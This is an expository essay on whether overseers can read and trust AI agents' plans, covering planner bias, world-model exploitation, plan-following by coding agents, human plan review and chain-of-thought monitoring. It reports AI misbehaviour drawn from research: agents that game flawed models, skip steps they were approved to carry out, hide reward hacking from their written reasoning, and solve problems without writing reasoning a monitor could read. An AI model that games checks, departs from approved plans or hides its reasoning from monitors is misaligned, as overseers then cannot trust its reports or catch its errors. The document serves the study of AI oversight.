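A planner may evaluate 1,000 plans, and the overseer sees the one with the best predicted total. That plan can rank first because it is good or because the world model made an error in its favour, and often for both reasons. The plans an agent chooses therefore tend to look better than they are. This happens even if a decoder shows exactly what the planner used and the errors average zero over all the plans it considered.

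### Errors that help a plan win

Suppose 20 plans are equally good. The planner's estimate for each has an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The estimate for a plan picked at random would be right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 1.9 points too high on average. With 1,000 equally good plans, the highest estimate is about 3.2 points too high on average.

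*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are unbiased. The expected disappointment grows slowly as the number of options increases. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average overestimate among $n$ equally good plans is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a standard result that *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) uses to study random walks. This limit is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 plans and $5.3\sigma$ for a million. It also holds when the errors are correlated. For example, if the model underestimates every route's travel time by ten seconds, choosing the fastest route adds nothing to the error.

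Errors also matter less when some plans are clearly better than others. The warehouse robot's three options had totals of −4, −5 and −6. If those were the true values and each estimate had an independent error of the same size as before, the robot would choose the best option 73% of the time and overestimate its chosen option by 0.54 points on average. With options three points apart, the average overestimate would be only 0.07 points. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. They had originally printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in their simulation.

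A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers larger sets of options. If the true values of 20 plans vary as much as the errors do, the winner's estimate will be about 2.6 points above the average plan, but only half of that lead will be real. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposes using Bayes' rule to adjust the estimates for their uncertainty. Here, that means halving every plan's distance from the average. The ranking stays the same, so the agent acts as before, but the overseer sees a more realistic total. However, the engineer has to know how large the errors are to make this adjustment.

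The value function at the end of a plan can have the same bias. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or go on to a state with many possible actions, each worth −0.1 on average. Because the rewards vary randomly, one of those actions will probably look good after a few tries, and the agent may go on when it should have stopped. According to *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), such overestimates can persist in the planner TD-MPC because the value function evaluates a trained policy, but the planner chooses the actions. The agent then collects too little experience of what that policy would do, so it doesn't correct the estimates. In the warehouse table, this kind of error would be in the −2, which nobody can inspect.

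### How small errors grow

The size of the errors depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the best-known result about this, the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They showed that if a model's rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones, any policy will have nearly the same value in both. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the version that researchers now commonly use:

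$$|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the true value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is its value in the model. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in a one-step reward. $\epsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. If the model moves 0.01 of the probability from one state to another, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too low and the other 0.01 too high.

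The lemma assumes that reality and the model have the same states, actions and discount factor, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the two error limits hold in every state and for every policy. A learned model is unlikely to meet that last condition, because it may be far less accurate in situations that were rare in its training data.

The formula contains a square because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice. One wrong transition can affect all the later rewards, which add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a plan has roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which this can happen before discounting makes the rest unimportant.

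| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Number that multiplies $\epsilon_T$ | 45 | 4,950 |
| Largest error with 1% of probability misplaced | 0.9 | 99 |
| Same, with Lobel and Parr's tighter bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |

So a horizon ten times as long makes the standard bound 110 times as large. The standard bound is too pessimistic for long horizons because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr avoid this and obtain the limit

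$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

No smaller limit is possible, because one example reaches it. In a version of that example, a robot earns one point per step until it gets stuck for good, which has a 1% chance of happening at every step. The model leaves out this risk. With a discount of 0.99, the model's estimate of the journey's value is 100 points, but the true value is about 50. A person checking the model against reality one step at a time would find it correct 99 times out of 100.

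Many planners look a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting. For a horizon of $H$ steps, Lobel and Parr give the standard limit as $\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$. With the same 1% error, the limit is 0.1 points over five steps and about 12 over 50. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of growth as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

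These are worst cases, and errors don't always grow. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the error after $n$ steps is at most $\Delta(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$, where $\Delta$ is the one-step error and $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the one-step error is one centimetre, the total never exceeds five centimetres when $K=0.8$, but it can reach almost two metres after 20 steps when $K=1.2$.

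An overestimate does no harm if the planner still chooses the right plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore examines whether a model ranks policies correctly. It defines *model exploitation* as a reversal, where one policy scores higher in the model but the other scores higher in reality. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, any model that fails to match the true ranking reverses at least one pair, unless all policies tie in one of the two rankings. That reversal could be tiny, so the paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which large reversals are impossible. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, then for effective horizons of up to 11 steps, it can't reverse two policies that differ by more than one point both in the model and in reality. This covers a discount factor of 0.9 but not 0.99.

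### The monsters that never fired

The best-known example of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a scenario from the video game Doom in which it has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used 10,000 recorded games of random play to train a model that predicts the next latent state and whether the agent will die. It then trained a small controller entirely inside that model, keeping the versions that survived longest. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game.

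To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the model's predictions. They controlled the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. Higher values give more varied predictions.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
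| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers that scored almost perfectly in the model did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to score well in the model, because the model had become so predictable that its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The best real score came at 1.15, where the model was harder than the game and the controller scored lower in the model than in the game. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less.

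Ha and Schmidhuber's agent was a reactive policy, so it exploited the flaws in its world model during training. Developers still train agents inside learned models. *WoVR* (2026) warns that when robots practise inside a video model, the video can show them succeeding when they would have failed in reality.

A planner can exploit its model in a similar way, but it does so each time it acts. It compares action sequences instead of controllers and keeps the ones with the best predicted results. If the planner had used the Doom model, an overseer might have watched a predicted video of a quiet room and approved the plan. A trained policy's exploit tends to recur, so testers may notice it in the real game. A planner searches again from every new situation and may find a model error that no tester has seen. But it can also observe the real room after each action and replan.

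### Exploitation in current planners

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in planners with latent states. One of the models tested was LeWorldModel, whose planner refines its action sequences in rounds. The researchers stopped the search after every round and ran the current plan in a simulator.

The effect was clearest in a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door to reach the next room. With a model called DINO-WM, the plans worked in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, but in only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. Within 30 rounds, the search found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but for 64 of those it ended with a plan that failed.

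The researchers also measured how much of the predicted difference between two plans carried over to the simulator. After 10 rounds, 85% did on average. This fell to 44% after 20 rounds, when the search was choosing between plans based mostly on prediction errors.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven of them went on to fail between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. The other six failed at most 8% of such problems, and two of those six failed none.

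The failed plans are hard to recognise from what the model predicts. Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores separated them from working plans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The best score based on the model's predictions reached only 0.63. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a decoded picture of the ending would probably look normal. Impossible positions in the Gomoku search tree were blurry, but an overseer can't count on such a warning.

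Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving twice as far per action as the stored positions did. The model had learned both, and its error on test data was normal. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared plans from different sources in a maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. From each of 300 saved situations, they carried out eight plans that were each the best result of a long search, eight action sequences from the training data, and eight proposals from a network trained to suggest actions for a given goal. They call the gap between the actual and predicted distance from the goal "optimism".

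| Source of the plans | Average optimism | How often the model picked the best of the eight | Real distance from the goal after the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | 17.4 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Training data | 1.9 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Trained proposals | 1.2 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model was no better at picking the best of the eight search winners than random guessing, which would succeed 12.5% of the time. If an overseer had been shown the runners-up alongside the chosen plan, each with its score, the ranking would have been meaningless. The same model ranked recorded actions much better, but those actions led to the worst results because nobody had selected them for the goal.

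However, *Dream-MPC* reports that predicted and actual returns differed only slightly in the pendulum task Acrobot. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at each step may explain the small differences, but it made this comparison only for Acrobot.

### What the remedies do to legibility

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Engineers train several models, called an ensemble, and lower a plan's score when the models disagree about it. The disagreement can also help an overseer see which predictions to doubt. But the penalty changes what counts as a correct explanation. Suppose the warehouse robot avoids aisle B because its models disagree about what is there. The explanation "aisle B is slower" would then be false. The display should show the predicted total and the penalty separately, so that the overseer can see which one determined the robot's choice.

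Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. On Wall, an ensemble of five models raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, well below the 82% that Tian and colleagues achieved by correcting the positions in the data.

Shortening the horizon limits how far errors can build up and gives the overseer a shorter, probably more accurate prediction to review. However, the planner then relies more on its value function. In the warehouse robot's predicted four-point loss from turning left, the value function supplies two points with a two-step horizon and would supply three with a one-step horizon. The visible steps therefore become more reliable but account for less of the choice. A pessimistic value function can make search safer, as it did for Chang and colleagues' simulated robots, but an overseer should then read the plan's totals as cautious estimates instead of forecasts.

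Another approach is to keep the search close to actions that are common in the training data, because models like MuZero's are less accurate about unfamiliar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) searches around the action that a trained policy suggests, and states that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and colleagues start from the trained proposals, improve them with five short steps and use the world model to choose among them. In the maze, this raised the success rate from 67.6% to 89.1% and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation.

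The predictions on the screen are then more likely to be right, but the decision may depend more on the network that made the proposals. How much it does varies by task. In the maze, carrying out a single proposal succeeded in 44.7% of cases, and choosing from a larger set without the improvement steps succeeded in 78.7%, so the comparison clearly mattered. In a task with a cube and another with four rooms, a single proposal always succeeded, so an overseer who studied the comparison between plans would learn little about why the agent succeeded.

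*SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that all these methods have a drawback. If the agent stays where its model is reliable, it misses any better plans that lie elsewhere. If a person asks why it never considers an unusual route, the answer may be that the engineers kept the search away from it.

Tian and colleagues propose a different check. They train a small network to estimate the total movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 76%, and it added at most about 3% to planning time on the tasks they timed. It didn't help planners that were already sound, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. Showing overseers the size of the mismatch could be useful, since they would see when a plan's actions don't match its predicted states. But Tian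 and colleagues tested it as a way to steer the search, which is easier than deciding whether a single plan will fail.

Engineers can also improve the model where the planner tends to go wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this by correcting the trajectories the planner produces and training the model on them. For legibility, this is better than the other remedies because it adds no penalty to the score and doesn't hide more of the decision in another network. If it works, the overseer sees the same kind of plan with fewer errors.

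Adding randomness to the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, makes the display harder to read because the model predicts a different future each time. One film can't represent the plan, so the overseer would need to see several films or a summary of how much they vary.

### Does replanning solve the problem?

Advocates of model predictive control can reply that a flawed plan rarely matters, because the agent carries out only the beginning of it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that frequent feedback corrects the model's drift. If the warehouse robot moves less far than predicted, the next camera image shows its true position, so the error doesn't carry over into the next plan.

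The results of Tian and colleagues partly support this. The table shows how often agents reached their goals.

| Task | One plan, carried out in full | With replanning | With replanning and the movement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 88% | 89% |
| Cube | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Two rooms | 77% | 85% | 87% |

Replanning helped in every task. The gain on Wall was large partly because the procedure with replanning also stopped each search after ten rounds, before the plans got worse. With that limit, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and the second brought the total to 88%. On the cube task, replanning recovered less, and the movement check still added 11 percentage points.

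Replanning can't undo harm that an action has already done. If the model has left out the worker in aisle A, the next camera image may arrive too late. Replanning also doesn't remove the bias in what the overseer sees, because each new plan was also chosen because it scored better than the alternatives. A robot might report that it is four steps from the loading bay, take one step, and then report that it is still four steps away. It could eventually arrive even though every forecast was too optimistic.

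A high success rate with replanning therefore doesn't show that the displayed plan would work if carried out in full. An overseer who approves one small, reversible step at a time can mostly ignore this, but it matters a great deal to one who approves the whole plan and then turns to something else, or who supervises an agent like LeWorldModel's, which carries out 25 actions before making a new observation.

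## Do plans written in words give overseers a better view?

Many agents in use today are language models, which can write their plans in ordinary sentences. An overseer can read "I'll check the calendar, then book the 9:15 flight" without a decoder. Text is therefore the most readable kind of plan, but it is often the least reliable guide to what the agent will do. A language model can write one plan and carry out another, whereas the warehouse planner's program always picks the row with the highest total.

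### How words can lead to actions

Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot. In the simplest design, it writes "Aisle B is blocked, so I'll take aisle A" and then a command, "turn left". The same network generates both piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the plan can influence the command. The camera image and the original instructions can influence it too, and no rule gives the plan priority. The network may also have been likely to output "turn left" before it wrote the plan, in which case the sentence about aisle B would be a justification added afterwards. LeCun classes language-model agents as reactive, which fits this design in one respect, since the program never compares predicted outcomes, even if the text mentions some.

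Other agents write the plan, then wait for a person to approve it before starting work. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer this as a "plan mode". After approval, the same network that wrote the plan carries it out, and can still depart from it.

A language model can also serve as the world model of a true planner. It describes in words what each option would lead to, a scoring step rates the descriptions, and the agent carries out the option with the best score. The descriptions are therefore linked much more tightly to the action here.

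### Do agents follow a written plan?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit code. In each run, SWE-agent used one of four models to try to fix a real bug. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. The agent was given this plan in its instructions, so these results are about following a plan, regardless of who wrote it.

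They scored each run by

$$\text{compliance}=(C\cdot O\cdot F)^{1/3}$$

where $C$ is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, $O$ is the share that it began in the right order, and $F$ drops below 1 if it adds phases that aren't in the plan. In one run, the agent found the code, changed it and submitted the result without testing anything. It completed two of the four phases, so $C$ and $O$ are both 0.5, $F$ is 1, and the score is 0.63. The bug was still there.

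Compliance with the plan varied a lot between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, while Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

The agents fixed fewer bugs without a plan, and a poor plan was worse than none. More surprisingly, deleting a phase from the plan hurt performance even when the agent usually ignored that phase. A plan can therefore influence an agent without describing what the agent will do, so an overseer can't rely on it as a forecast.

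### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing money and booking flights. The agent, based on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans were flawed.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The share of tasks with a correct result was 47% in the group that could only edit the plan, 53% in the group that could only approve or correct each action, 56% in the group that could do both, and 54% in the group that could do neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

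Editing made the three correct plans worse on average. In a task about setting alarms, 89–95% of the results were correct when people left the plan alone and 75–82% when they could edit it. Editing helped with one flawed plan, for a user who wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, and because the agent took only one action per step, it always left one out. People who could edit the plan got the right result in 10–13% of cases, and nobody else did. The step itself sounded sensible, so people could see the fault only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

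Participants also said whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome. The table compares the answers of the group that could not change anything with the results the agent achieved for them. The figures for their answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change money | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
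| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust was high for every plan, whether or not it worked. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure misled them. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Letting participants edit the plans or correct the actions did not make their trust more accurate.

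Their measure of accurate trust is debatable, though. It treats trust as justified if the plan was correct, so the 81% who trusted the trip plan count as right, although the agent almost always failed, and the 79% who trusted the credit card plan count as wrong, although the agent usually succeeded. But participants' trust would look no more accurate if judged by results, since they trusted the trip plan slightly more than the credit card plan.

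The trip failed because the plan left open the choice of itinerary, and the agent often picked one that didn't match the request. People who could correct individual actions raised the success rate to 22–23%. Across all the groups, about a third of the correct plans led to a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

Today's agents carry out steps far more reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so a correct plan is now a better guide to the result. That reliability doesn't help people notice a flawed plan. The experiment had no group that worked without a written plan, so it can't show whether seeing one helps.

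### Approving a coding agent's plan

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans from coding agents. Practitioners should be better placed than most people to judge these plans, because they know the subject and can look at the code. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the code later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

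Reviewers could not find some faults by reading the plan. In one case, an agent proposed a component that could not work because of a network restriction. The restriction appeared only in another team's documentation, which the agent had missed. The plan was clear, but a reviewer who didn't already know about the restriction had no reason to doubt the plan.

High approval rates are weak evidence that plans are good. Felder and colleagues cite a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its coding plans. That could mean that 82% of the plans were good, or that users seldom read them closely.

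Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, to encourage closer reading of plans. Its plans list the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, mark unusual decisions and end every phase with checks that the work must pass. Reviewers can comment on any part. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on, one with Waypoint and one with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

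| Measure | Waypoint | Normal plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

After using both, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a three-question quiz after each task did not differ significantly. A quiz that short, with so few people, could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, the developers were more willing to approve with Waypoint, without any measured gain in understanding. The researchers did not plant errors in the plans, so the study does not show whether Waypoint would help people reject a bad one.

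Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further human help. The researchers checked whether the agents had kept 51 commitments, such as requirements or tests, that developers had added during the review. The agents kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with normal plan mode. Waypoint makes the agent record evidence for each check as it works, which may explain the difference better than its clearer layout does.

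The broken commitments would have been easy to miss. One developer asked the agent to check its work against every requirement at the end. The agent put this step in the plan and the developer approved it, but the run ended without the check. All 32 programs passed every test the researchers ran, including one that lacked the web and mobile changes that were in its plan. An overseer who had read that plan and then seen the test results would have believed the job was complete.

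Plans can still be valuable when an agent departs from them, because reviewers can compare them with the finished work. It is less clear whether they improve software in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which looks at plan files in open-source projects, calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question. It found that the files most often contain steps, the locations of the code to change, and tests. A reader can learn from these what the agent intends to do, but an overseer would also need to know what the agent expects to happen and why it rejected the alternatives.

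### Predicting web pages in words

WebDreamer, an agent that uses websites, writes down such expectations for several options. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe how it chooses each click:

1. A language model proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
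3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the new page and starts again.

In symbols, the agent chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \text{score}\big(\text{sim}(o_t,a)\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the current page, $\text{sim}$ is the written prediction and $\text{score}$ is its average rating. In an example from a shopping site, the agent compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" gets the best score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

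WebDreamer uses model predictive control with sentences as the predicted states. Unlike a planner with latent states, it scores the same sentences that an overseer can read. The overseer can also check each prediction against the page that appears after the click.

The rating is harder to understand, because a large network produces the rating "on track" and its reasons are as hidden as those for the −2 in the warehouse robot's table. A short description may also omit something important, such as a box that signs the user up for a subscription, and then neither the scoring model nor the overseer can take it into account.

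Indirect evidence suggests that the written predictions affect the agent's choices. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, a reactive agent succeeded in 17.6% of tasks. WebDreamer succeeded in 23.6% when GPT-4o wrote the predictions, but in only 17.2% when a much smaller model did. After the researchers trained the small model on 3.1 million examples of page changes, the figure rose to 21.9%. Better predictions would be unlikely to improve results if they did not affect the scoring model's output. A more direct test would be to edit one description, for instance from "adds the item to the basket" to "places the order", and see whether the agent chooses a different action.

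WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. At that setting, an overseer would learn what the agent expects from its next click, but not how it plans to finish the task. WebDreamer also took two to three times as long as the reactive agent. Gu and colleagues measured how often the agent succeeded, so their results don't show whether a person reading the predictions would stop a bad click.

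### Does written reasoning show what caused the action?

Unlike WebDreamer, most agents write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and then act. Researchers often study its *monitorability*, or how well a reader can use it to identify things about the model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. The reader in these studies is often another AI system, partly because the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of words, far more than a person could read before each action.

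There is a strong case for reading an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warn that it may be fragile.

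One reason to expect written reasoning to be faithful is that a model may need it to solve the problem. Most people can't multiply 4,729 by 368 without paper, so what they write down shows how they got the answer. But they can multiply 12 by 3 in their heads, so any working they show may have nothing to do with how they did it. Similarly, the steps a model writes out must be part of its computation if it can't solve the problem without them, but not necessarily if it can.

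Models are quickly losing the need to reason in writing. Ward, Gould and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its tests of unreleased models. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models in the institute's earlier tests was about six minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would take between two and three years, although the two groups may not have used comparable problems.

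AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without writing anything and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Models get better at solving problems without writing as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase their control over their written reasoning. The researchers expect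 more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

If they are right, ordinary training can make written reasoning less informative, because predicting text well is a basic aim of training a language model. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning.

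Findings on how training affects models' control over their written reasoning are less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling it and got worse with more training after the initial stage. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a form of that later training, can make them better at it. The effect may depend on the model or the kind of training.

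None of these measurements directly shows that a particular piece of reasoning is unfaithful. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures "imperfect proxies". A model that can solve a problem without writing down its steps may still use the steps when it does write them. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the written steps and see whether the action changes, as Bush and colleagues did with the hidden plans in Sokoban.

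Training can also make the text a less reliable guide to behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a small experiment about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When training put pressure on the reasoning text itself, the share of reward hacks that the text didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. An overseer who saw fewer mentions in the first run might have thought that the model had improved, although signs of reward hacking had increased.

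Developers may be able to train in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning $C$. If the warehouse robot is equally likely to turn left or right, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals which way it will turn removes all of that uncertainty, and reasoning that fits both turns equally well removes none.

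The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe answers. However, it rewards reasoning that predicts the answer, whether or not that reasoning is faithful. A robot that wrote "I'm going to turn left" and then turned left would earn the full reward even if it turned for a reason it never wrote down. Bakker and Anwar also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the training may do more than make the answer easier to predict.

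## What can an overseer verify?

An overseer who can read a plan still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a delivery robot has brought a box of medicine to a clinic and has to wait until a nurse is free to take it. The robot plans one minute ahead and compares two places to wait:

| Plan | Predicted reward over the next minute | Estimated value after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the bay by the door | −3 | −1 | −4 |
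| Wait in the side yard | −4 | −2 | −6 |

The robot parks in the bay, and everything it predicted for that minute comes true. Ten minutes later, an ambulance arrives and can't get in. By then, the medicine has also spoiled because the box was standing in the sun. The robot's world model can represent other vehicles, but the plan ended long before the ambulance came. The model has no variable for the temperature of the box, so no plan, however long, would have predicted the spoiled medicine.

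The table lists five ways the overseer could have checked this plan, ordered roughly by how much evidence a pass gives that the action is good.

| Check | What the overseer compares | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the search | The logged action with the action the search produces again | The program, its networks and settings, and the saved state | Every mistake in the original run |
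| Test predictions against known rules | Predicted states with what is possible | Readable states and someone who knows the rules | Predictions that are possible but wrong |
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Each predicted state with the next observation | Saved predictions and reliable sensors | Options the agent rejected, and harm that is already done |
| Test limits on the predicted path | Predicted states with limits that people have set | States that include the limited quantities | Errors in the model, and anything after the horizon |
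| Judge the objective and the final values | What the agent scores with what people want | Knowledge of the purpose and of long-term results | Consequences that nobody has thought of |

### The five checks at the clinic

An auditor can detect a false record by loading the saved state, repeating the search with the same networks, settings and random numbers, and checking whether the same action comes out. If someone has altered the log, or a language model has invented a reason, the results won't match. Lam and colleagues call their planner's tree a "sound certificate of the decision", which is right in the sense that anyone can recompute the choice from it. At the clinic, the rerun gives −4 and −6 again, which confirms how the robot chose but gives the overseer no information about ambulances.

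An overseer can check a plan against known rules, which bring in some knowledge from outside the model. For example, a script searched the Tug of War trees for bases that regained health. For the clinic robot, the rules might be that the battery can't gain charge away from a charger and that the box can't move by itself, and the plan breaks neither. Lam and colleagues suggest also showing people how closely each part of a tree resembles parts that someone has already checked. An overseer with little time could then start with the unfamiliar parts.

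Comparing predictions with outcomes works like LeWorldModel's measure of surprise. The designers have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. Suppose the robot's position sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the program makes ten comparisons a second. An alarm set at three centimetres would go off by chance about every 37 seconds. An alarm set at five centimetres would go off by chance about every two days, but it would miss most four-centimetre errors that lasted for a single comparison.

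The system also needs a way to respond to an alarm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending a proposal to prove AI systems safe, suggests switching to a more cautious backup controller. It discusses a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that imitates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one.

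At the clinic, the monitor raises no alarm because the robot is exactly where it predicted it would be. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey drawing on 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. Errors can also enter when an agent observes, remembers, evaluates, acts or updates its model, and the clinic robot's error was in evaluating. The monitor also tests only the plan the robot carries out. The robot never waits in the yard, so the −4 for the first minute there is never checked.

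Checking the predicted path against limits can prevent harm because it happens before the robot moves. Predictive controllers routinely do this with the limits whose shadow prices engineers read. An overseer can add limits, such as a minimum distance from people, and check them with a separately built model. The plan to wait in the bay would pass because the robot stays below its speed limit, touches nothing and stops inside the marked lines.

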